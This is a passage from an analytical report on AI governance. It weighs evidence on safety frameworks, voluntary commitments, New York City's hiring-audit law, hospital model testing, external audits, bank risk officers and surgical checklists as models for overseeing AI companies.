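The gap was widest on governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practice reached 75%. Banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could close much of this gap by copying others. Even the combined best practice reached only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests some of the methods for it do not exist yet.

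| Part of the structure | Best score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the twelve score at least 50% |
| Board risk committee | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | Nine score 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Three score 25% and eight score 0% |
| Risk committee of managers | 90% (G42) | None scores above 25% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven score 0%, including OpenAI |

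Most companies have described how they decide on a release, but few have named anyone whose job is to challenge the decision or to check later whether the company followed its own rules.

These scores measure documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse. For example, xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The scores also don't measure quality, since a company can get credit for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

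The frameworks have also changed. The study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The 34% is therefore out of date, but the criteria are still useful for reading the current version critically.

### A broader scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

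Five companies appear in both studies, which differ most on Google DeepMind.

| Company | Governance score from Stelling and colleagues | Governance and accountability grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- |

The institute's governance grade covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, including past incidents, so a company can score well with a vague framework or badly despite a good policy. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers objected that Meta was enforcing an agreement that stops someone from criticising the company.

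The index also found that frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

The institute that publishes the index campaigns on AI risk, so the index is not a neutral audit. On publication, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures its agreement with a policy rather than the quality of its oversight. The institute chose outside experts to do the grading, which helps, but it acknowledges that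 it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. The index's evidence also predates the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and the dismissals at OpenAI.

### Ordinary firms

Companies that only use AI rarely publish a framework, so the evidence on them comes mostly from surveys. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's AI institute HAI, includes a survey the institute ran with the consulting firm McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, and the share in which no department had primary responsibility for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. Organisations most often gave that responsibility to information security staff (21%), followed by risk and compliance staff (19%) and dedicated AI governance staff (17%).

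Practice seems to lag behind the policies. Average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means a firm is still introducing its practices and 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. The share of organisations that rated their response to AI incidents as good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%. Only 8% reported an incident, so this fall may reflect the experience of a small group. Firms may also have started to judge themselves more strictly, which would be a healthy sign.

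The survey left out China and relied on business leaders' descriptions of their own firms. McKinsey also earns money by advising companies on AI. Its figures are good evidence that firms are writing policies, but much weaker evidence that anyone follows them.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept them (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

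The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. Only Google and Inflection could show that they gave their trust and safety teams real power, for instance by making those teams' assessments part of the pre-launch process.

A zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it said nothing publicly. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and companies have good reason to keep details of their security from attackers. But every security question had a "yes" from at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping an attacker.

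High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made no such products passed automatically. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they would surely have done that anyway to attract customers. The study therefore can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and came with no way to monitor them. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it. The companies that signed the White House accord could do the same after its December and January deadlines.

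### New York City's hiring law

New York City has made disclosure compulsory. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1,500 a day.

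For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these disclosures as job applicants would, about five months after the law took effect. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so we can't conclude that some 95% of employers were breaking the law. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would have to publish an audit, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Employers decide this for themselves, much as US agencies decide whether a system is a "principal basis" for a decision.

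Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but cannot tell whether there was a duty to comply. They list seven possible explanations for an employer's silence:

- It does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
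- It has an audit but keeps it private to avoid legal risk.
- It has an audit and notifies applicants by email or post instead of on its website.
- It has posted the documents where few people would find them.

Only some of these would be breaches. The fifth is tempting because a published audit could help someone sue for discrimination, and such a lawsuit can cost far more than the fine.

This may also explain why almost every published hiring audit reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, and US regulators treat a value below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. By that measure, the lender's credit model in the earlier example would have fallen from 0.86 to 0.55 after the vendor's update. Either the hiring tools were mostly fair or employers with worse results did not publish their audits, and the published audits cannot show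 which.

A small change to the law could require every employer above a certain size to file a signed statement that it uses no such tool, or explain why the law does not cover the one it has. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and any false statement would carry the name of the person who signed it.

### Enforcement that existed on paper

The city's enforcement was also weaker in practice than on paper. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department therefore could not treat a lack of complaints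 as a sign that employers were obeying the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had an enforcement workbook for such reviews but did not use it or consult the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

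The test calls and the repeated reviews are worth copying because they need few resources and do not rely on people's descriptions of their own work. A board member can send a test warning through the company's reporting channel and see who replies, or ask a second team to repeat ten finished reviews. An internal auditor can ask the person who runs a procedure for the last completed example. Nobody at the department could have met that request with a completed workbook for those 32 companies.

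The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a later state audit, which found that the city relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest yearly list contained a record number of tools, but that does not show how many are missing. Comparing the list with the agencies' software purchases could give an estimate.

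### Records of changed decisions

The best evidence that a structure has real power is a record of decisions it changed. But once people know that someone is counting these decisions, they can produce them just to raise the count.

| Record to ask for | How to game it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or altered | Set a launch date nobody expects to meet, or call an engineering delay a safety delay | Read the engineers' own schedule, and compare the product before and after review |
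| Objections upheld | Invite many small objections and accept them all | Read the objections that would have cost the most |
| Overrides by human reviewers | Give reviewers a quota, or let a supervisor restore the system's decision later | Follow a random sample to the final outcome |
| Overdue audit findings | Extend the deadlines, or close a finding when a manager promises to fix it | Count from the original deadline, and retest closed findings |
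| Board minutes | Have lawyers add a standard phrase about thorough discussion | Compare the minutes with the papers directors received and with what happened next |

Totals are the easiest part to manipulate. A company that upheld 45 of the 50 objections it received in a year would look responsive. It could have done so by accepting 45 requests for clearer documentation and rejecting five requests for a later launch, the only ones that would have cost it money.

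Extending deadlines can also hide overdue audit findings. If 12 of 40 findings are overdue and managers get new deadlines for 10 of them, the next report will show only two as overdue, even though nobody has fixed any of the findings. The board's audit committee should see the old and new dates and who agreed to each extension.

Board minutes need the most sceptical reading, because since the Blue Bell case companies' lawyers have had good reason to make sure that the minutes mention safety. A specific question is better evidence of oversight than a general discussion. If a director asked in March why a test had failed, the April papers should contain an answer.

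The checker should choose the cases, because a company asked for examples will offer its best ones. A sensible sample includes a few releases picked at random and the most profitable one. For each release, the checker can trace who objected, who decided, what changed and what the company lost as a result. A serious loss, such as a large customer leaving because of a delay, is hard to fake.

Outsiders seldom see any of this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee asked for two delays, which the public knows mainly because the committee's chair had to testify in a lawsuit. Regulators and embedded evaluators can see more if their access covers records of decisions as well as models. A company could also publish a yearly count of delayed and altered releases, briefly describe those that are no longer sensitive, and let its external auditor confirm the list.

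A newly formed team has no record of past decisions to check, so its board can run a drill instead. Stelling and colleagues note that Nvidia's framework similarly promises regular safety drills for emergencies. In the board's drill, the head of internal audit could submit an invented system for approval, with a failed test deep in the file and a launch planned for the following week. This would show whether the reviewers can find the problem and are willing to report it, but not whether the chief executive would accept delaying a real product.

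## Whether these structures make AI systems more trustworthy

An organisation can pass all these checks and still run bad AI systems. A review committee might delay ten releases for good reasons without making any of the products safer. To find out whether oversight works, somebody has to measure the systems and their effects on people.

### What to measure

Five results matter most:

- **Accuracy:** how often the system is right about the organisation's own cases
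- **Fairness:** whether some groups suffer more of its errors than others
- **Security:** how often attackers manage to trick the system or steal it
- **Honest reporting:** whether an independent retest gives the results that the organisation published
- **Harm:** how many people the system hurts and how badly, relative to how much they use it

Health researcher Paige Nong and colleagues, who studied AI in US hospitals, similarly want models to be fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

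A system's trustworthiness is different from the trust people place in it. In the European Commission's experiment on human review, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, so their trust did not show which system deserved it. A certificate or a well-known person on an ethics board could also raise trust without changing the product.

Many studies measure an intermediate step between oversight structures and trustworthy systems, such as whether a hospital tests its models. This is a reasonable measure, because an organisation that never looks for errors will correct few of them. But testing doesn't help anyone if the hospital finds that a model is biased and keeps using it.

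### Why the effect is hard to find

Careful organisations tend to choose more oversight. A bank that hires a strong risk officer probably had cautious managers already, and they might have avoided trouble without the officer. A simple comparison of banks with and without strong risk officers would credit the officers with the effects of the managers' caution.

Organisations sometimes change their oversight structures because an AI incident has already happened. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) includes changes to board structure and oversight among its categories of response to such incidents. A researcher who compared companies a year after these changes might find that those with the newest committees had the worst records, and wrongly conclude that committees cause incidents.

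Good oversight also uncovers hidden incidents. Suppose one lender's system makes 10 harmful errors in a year and its staff find eight, while another's makes 20 and its staff find five. The first lender reports more incidents although its system makes half as many errors. Edmondson's study of medication errors found the same pattern.

The first of these distortions makes oversight look better than it is, and the other two make it look worse. A researcher who finds no difference between two groups of companies therefore cannot tell whether that result overstates or understates the effect of oversight.

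The incident counts are poor too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, classify and report AI incidents inconsistently, which makes individual incidents hard to compare. Totals also don't account for how much people use AI. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites Stanford's count of 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But if people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by more than a fifth.

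The same paper cites a report on data breaches in which 68% of the breached organisations had no AI governance policy. This figure supports having a policy only if policies were more common among organisations that weren't breached. For example, if 680 of 1,000 companies have no policy, and 68 of the 100 companies that suffer a breach have none, the breach rate is 10% with or without a policy.

Organisations also tend to change several things at once. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI restricted what its models could do in its research clusters, gained an AI safety researcher on its nonprofit board and agreed to let in outside evaluators. It also released new models. If it has fewer incidents in 2027, nobody will be able to tell which of these changes caused the drop.

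Serious harm is rare, which may be the hardest problem in testing whether oversight structures work. Suppose 2% of companies cause a serious AI accident in a given year, and a good oversight structure would halve that. A study would need about 2,300 companies with the structure and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The studies of frontier safety frameworks cover about a dozen companies.

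### What incident records show

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the most direct attempt to link oversight to incidents. It examines 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The researchers used software to search the reports for signs that the organisation had followed three sets of rules, including the EU AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale.

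Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. Organisations fully or partly met the EU monitoring duty in 87.5% of the 24 incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the others.

This very large gap follows almost by definition from how the software scored incidents. It counted the way an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring, so an incident that the organisation's own monitoring had caught was very likely to pass.

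A second comparison used the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, which also covers matters such as repairs and disclosure. Alignment with the framework was high or moderate in 95.8% of the internally detected incidents and 58.1% of the others. This gap is smaller than the first and a little more informative, although this score also includes monitoring.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 is a small number and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. The database also contains only failures, so an organisation whose oversight prevented all harm does not appear in it. The main EU duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so "compliant" here means only that a report described something resembling what the law will require.

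The study is more useful as a description of what happens after a failure. In 57.5% of the incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, but mostly after the harm was done. Reports mentioned continuous monitoring in only 9.4%. Some organisations may have monitored their systems without reporters mentioning it, but the figures suggest that organisations learn about most publicly known AI failures from outsiders.

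### Hospitals that test their models

Hospitals are the best place to look for a link between oversight and testing, because thousands of them use similar software and answer the same yearly survey. Most of their predictive models estimate things like which inpatients will get worse or who will miss an appointment. Nong and colleagues used the 2023 survey, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

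According to Healthcare Dive, the hospitals that tested with their own data were more likely to have high operating margins, to build their own models or to belong to a larger health system. These differences in money and skill are little help in judging which committee or reporting line works best.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) added another year of data for the US government. The survey's response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

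| Type of evaluation | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring after installation | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

As the last column shows, nearly all the hospitals that did not report testing for accuracy or bias said they did not know whether such testing was done. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital. If that officer cannot say whether anyone has checked a model for bias, the hospital's oversight structure has a problem, even if another department is testing the model well.

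The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models. Hospitals most often named a committee or task force for predictive AI (66%), and 74% named more than one body or person. Committees are common and testing is increasing, but this does not show that committees caused the increase. The accountability question was new in 2024, so researchers cannot yet use it to compare the same hospital before and after it formed a committee. Chang and colleagues write that it will be critical to understand how different frameworks contribute to effective evaluation.

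*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals in the same surveys. Hospitals in a health system were 26.8 percentage points more likely to use machine learning, after adjusting for size, location and other characteristics. Although the analysis covers adoption rather than the quality of testing, it suggests that a fair comparison of hospitals with and without committees would have to adjust for differences like these, since a large health system can probably afford both a committee and people to run the tests.

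Local testing would probably protect patients. In October 2026 the review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* described a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 that scored above 0.95 on public data and about 0.70 in hospital use. The score is roughly the chance that the tool ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A hospital that relied on the published figure would have badly overestimated the tool, and a test on its own patients could have corrected the mistake.

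Somebody still has to act on the results of testing. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had linked it to clear ownership, ways of correcting the model and routes for escalating problems. This is unsurprising, but the evidence comes from descriptions of particular projects, few of which could show what would have happened without these arrangements.

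Other health research is less helpful than its volume suggests. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* examined 19 frameworks and found that 16 emphasised monitoring and maintenance, but this shows only agreement about what hospitals should do. The October 2026 review included 22 studies, most of them observational or qualitative, and its one randomised trial tested an algorithm for detecting sepsis rather than a way of overseeing algorithms.

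That review also describes a study by Hwang and colleagues that followed 70 quality measures from 2022 to 2025. At hospitals that used AI, measures of pneumonia deaths and hospital-acquired conditions improved, while those of readmissions and compliance with sepsis treatment worsened. The study cannot establish that AI caused these trends, and even if AI did, they would reflect its use rather than its governance.

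There is little direct evidence. These studies show that many hospitals have committees and that more hospitals are testing their models, but none shows that a particular oversight arrangement reduced the harm AI did to patients.

### Surveys that credit governance with better results

Consulting firms' surveys offer only weak evidence to fill this gap, even when thousands of executives take part. They report that companies with stronger AI governance also get better results, but the same executive usually rates both, so someone who is pleased with the company's AI may score both highly. The results are often revenue or productivity, which can rise while customers suffer more errors. Profitable companies can also afford more governance, so the better results may be a cause of the stronger governance rather than an effect.

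The firms that run these surveys often also sell help with governance. This affects which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, although it does not make their numbers false. A survey would be more convincing if respondents described only the oversight structure and the results came from another source, such as complaints to a regulator or repeated tests of the product.

### A public audit of face analysis

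Older research on face analysis used repeated tests. In 2018 an outside audit called Gender Shades measured how well commercial software guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, and showed that their products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

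For comparison, the researchers tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.50%. Their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%. These poor results make it less likely that the whole industry had simply improved.

Amazon and Kairos, however, had no test result from the time of the first audit, so the comparison shows where the companies ended up but not how far each had come. Amazon might also have improved, from an even worse start. Five companies is also a very small sample. The three that the audit had named knew what kind of test they had failed, so they could have improved more on those photographs than in everyday use.

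Even so, this is better evidence than most of what exists on AI oversight, because the audit measured the products rather than the paperwork. It supports the claim that companies can fix a flaw quickly when an outsider measures it, names them in the published results and can repeat the test. The audit required no permission because anyone could buy access to the software, but an outsider cannot check in this way whether a frontier developer monitors its training runs. The result also does not show whether an internal committee would have found the flaw.

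On whether auditors tell the truth, the randomised experiment in Gujarat is stronger evidence.

### Banks in the financial crisis

Banking offers the best evidence on risk officers and board committees. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using six facts from its public filings:

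- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether the person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk was 4.7% across the whole sample.

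Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 10.64% lower tail risk in those years. From 1995 to 2010, the same increase was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. That would reduce an average fall of 4.7% on the worst days to about 4.1% to 4.4%, which is useful, but such a bank would still have done very badly in 2008.

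Banks with stronger risk officers might take less risk only because cautious banks choose both. In one test, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes any constant difference in culture, and the link remained. Further statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not fully explain the link either. But they think that the officers' influence and the bank's own caution both matter in practice, and that the two are very hard to separate.

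Two of their other findings support the sceptic's case. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's culture is slow to change and may shape both its risks and its controls. The most natural explanation of how risk officers helped would be that banks with stronger risk management held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that caused so much damage in 2008. The first results showed this difference, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted more carefully for bank size.

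For anyone setting up an AI company, appointing a chief risk officer is not enough. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, the year of the crash. By then, having a chief risk officer could not distinguish a safe bank from a risky one, but the officer's rank and pay and an active committee still could. The study does not show which of these mattered most, because its index combines them. Still, the finding is a reason to ask what an AI company pays its risk officer, as well as whether it has one.

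Some of this does not carry over to AI. Share prices gave the researchers a daily measure of each bank's risk, but no such measure exists for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. The losses in the study also fell on the banks' own shareholders, who had good reason to want a strong risk officer, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the company. A risk officer could therefore protect an AI company without making its products any safer, for example by arranging its contracts so that customers bear the losses.

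### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist works much like a release gate, because somebody has to confirm that the team has taken certain steps before it goes ahead. The World Health Organization's 19-item version is also meant to get surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists to talk to one another.

The first trial, reported in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after, at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Because the trial compared each hospital's patients before and after the change, other improvements at the same time could have contributed.

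The Canadian province of Ontario then tried surgical safety checklists on a much larger scale, and from July 2010 it required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals.

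| | Eight trial hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations or patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, for both | No, for either |

The Ontario study rules out a benefit on the scale of the first trial, where deaths nearly halved, but the checklist may still have helped. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the observed fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in those three months.

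Part of the difference may be because about 61% of the Ontario operations were on people who did not stay in hospital, few of whom were likely to die with or without a checklist. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the death rate among patients who did stay fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

Another possibility is that many teams completed the form without changing how they worked. In early 2013, almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies that included team training or a broader safety system had found benefits as large as those of the first trial. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used a special programme to introduce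 the checklist, so if training made the difference, it had to be better training than most of them provided.

Several people who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada criticised the Ontario study's methods in a reply published by Longwoods. They worried that the study would harm patients by discouraging hospitals from using the checklist. They had a stake in the checklist's success, but three months may not have been long enough for surgeons to change their habits. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a later review of 25 studies, found benefits in some places and not in others.

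The AI companies in the White House accord are more like the Ontario hospitals than the first eight hospitals. More than a third of the Ontario hospitals began using the checklist in April 2010, three months before public reporting started. The White House gave the AI companies less than a month to form their internal checking teams. A deadline can get an organisation to create a team quickly, but it cannot make a product manager listen to that team.

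AI companies are also worse placed than surgeons to learn from experience. A surgical team uses its checklist several times a day and soon finds out if a patient has an infection. A frontier developer makes a major release every few months, and the consequences of a bad decision may take years to appear, so the developer will take much longer to discover that a release gate is not working.

### The evidence for each arrangement

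The table rates how good the evidence is in its own field separately from how relevant it is to AI. "Strong" means a randomised experiment, or many experiments with similar results. "Moderate" means a comparison that measured real outcomes but left other explanations open, and "weak" means people's opinions of their own organisations, surveys of activity or single cases. A case like Robodebt can show in detail how oversight failed, but not how often similar arrangements succeed elsewhere.

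| Arrangement | Best evidence | Strength in its own field | What it says about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom the company neither picks nor pays | Randomised experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat | Strong | Likely to make reports more honest where there is an agreed measure |
| People who review AI decisions | Many experiments with people and AI | Strong | Applies directly: reviewers often miss errors, and do best where they know more than the system |
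| Public audits that name companies | Repeated tests of three companies, with two rivals, by Raji and Buolamwini | Moderate | Applies directly, but only to flaws that outsiders can measure |
| A powerful risk officer and an active board committee | 72 banks from 1995 to 2010, studied by Ellul and Yerramilli | Moderate | Suggests that rank and pay matter, but the banks' losses fell on their own shareholders |
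| Checklists and release gates | Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and across Ontario | Moderate, with conflicting results | A warning that required steps can become paperwork |
| Committees for hospital AI | National surveys, including that of Chang and colleagues | Weak | Shows that committees and testing are common, not that one causes the other |
| Monitoring of AI in use | 480 public incidents, coded by Mumtaz and colleagues | Weak | Nearly circular, and does not measure harm |
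| Internal audit | Survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany | Weak | Perceived benefits only, and not for AI |
| Named managers with personal liability | UK financial firms' opinions of their own regime | Weak | Suggests that managers behave differently, not that systems improve |
| Confidential reports of near misses | Five decades of use in aviation | Weak on the size of the effect | Shows that people will report if they feel safe, but AI staff are easier to identify |
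| A board or trust that can stop management | A few episodes at AI companies | Weak | Shows how such power can fail, and that a committee can delay a release when nobody resists |
| Legal advice, ombudsmen and appeals in agencies | Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal | Weak | Shows that officials can ignore all three |
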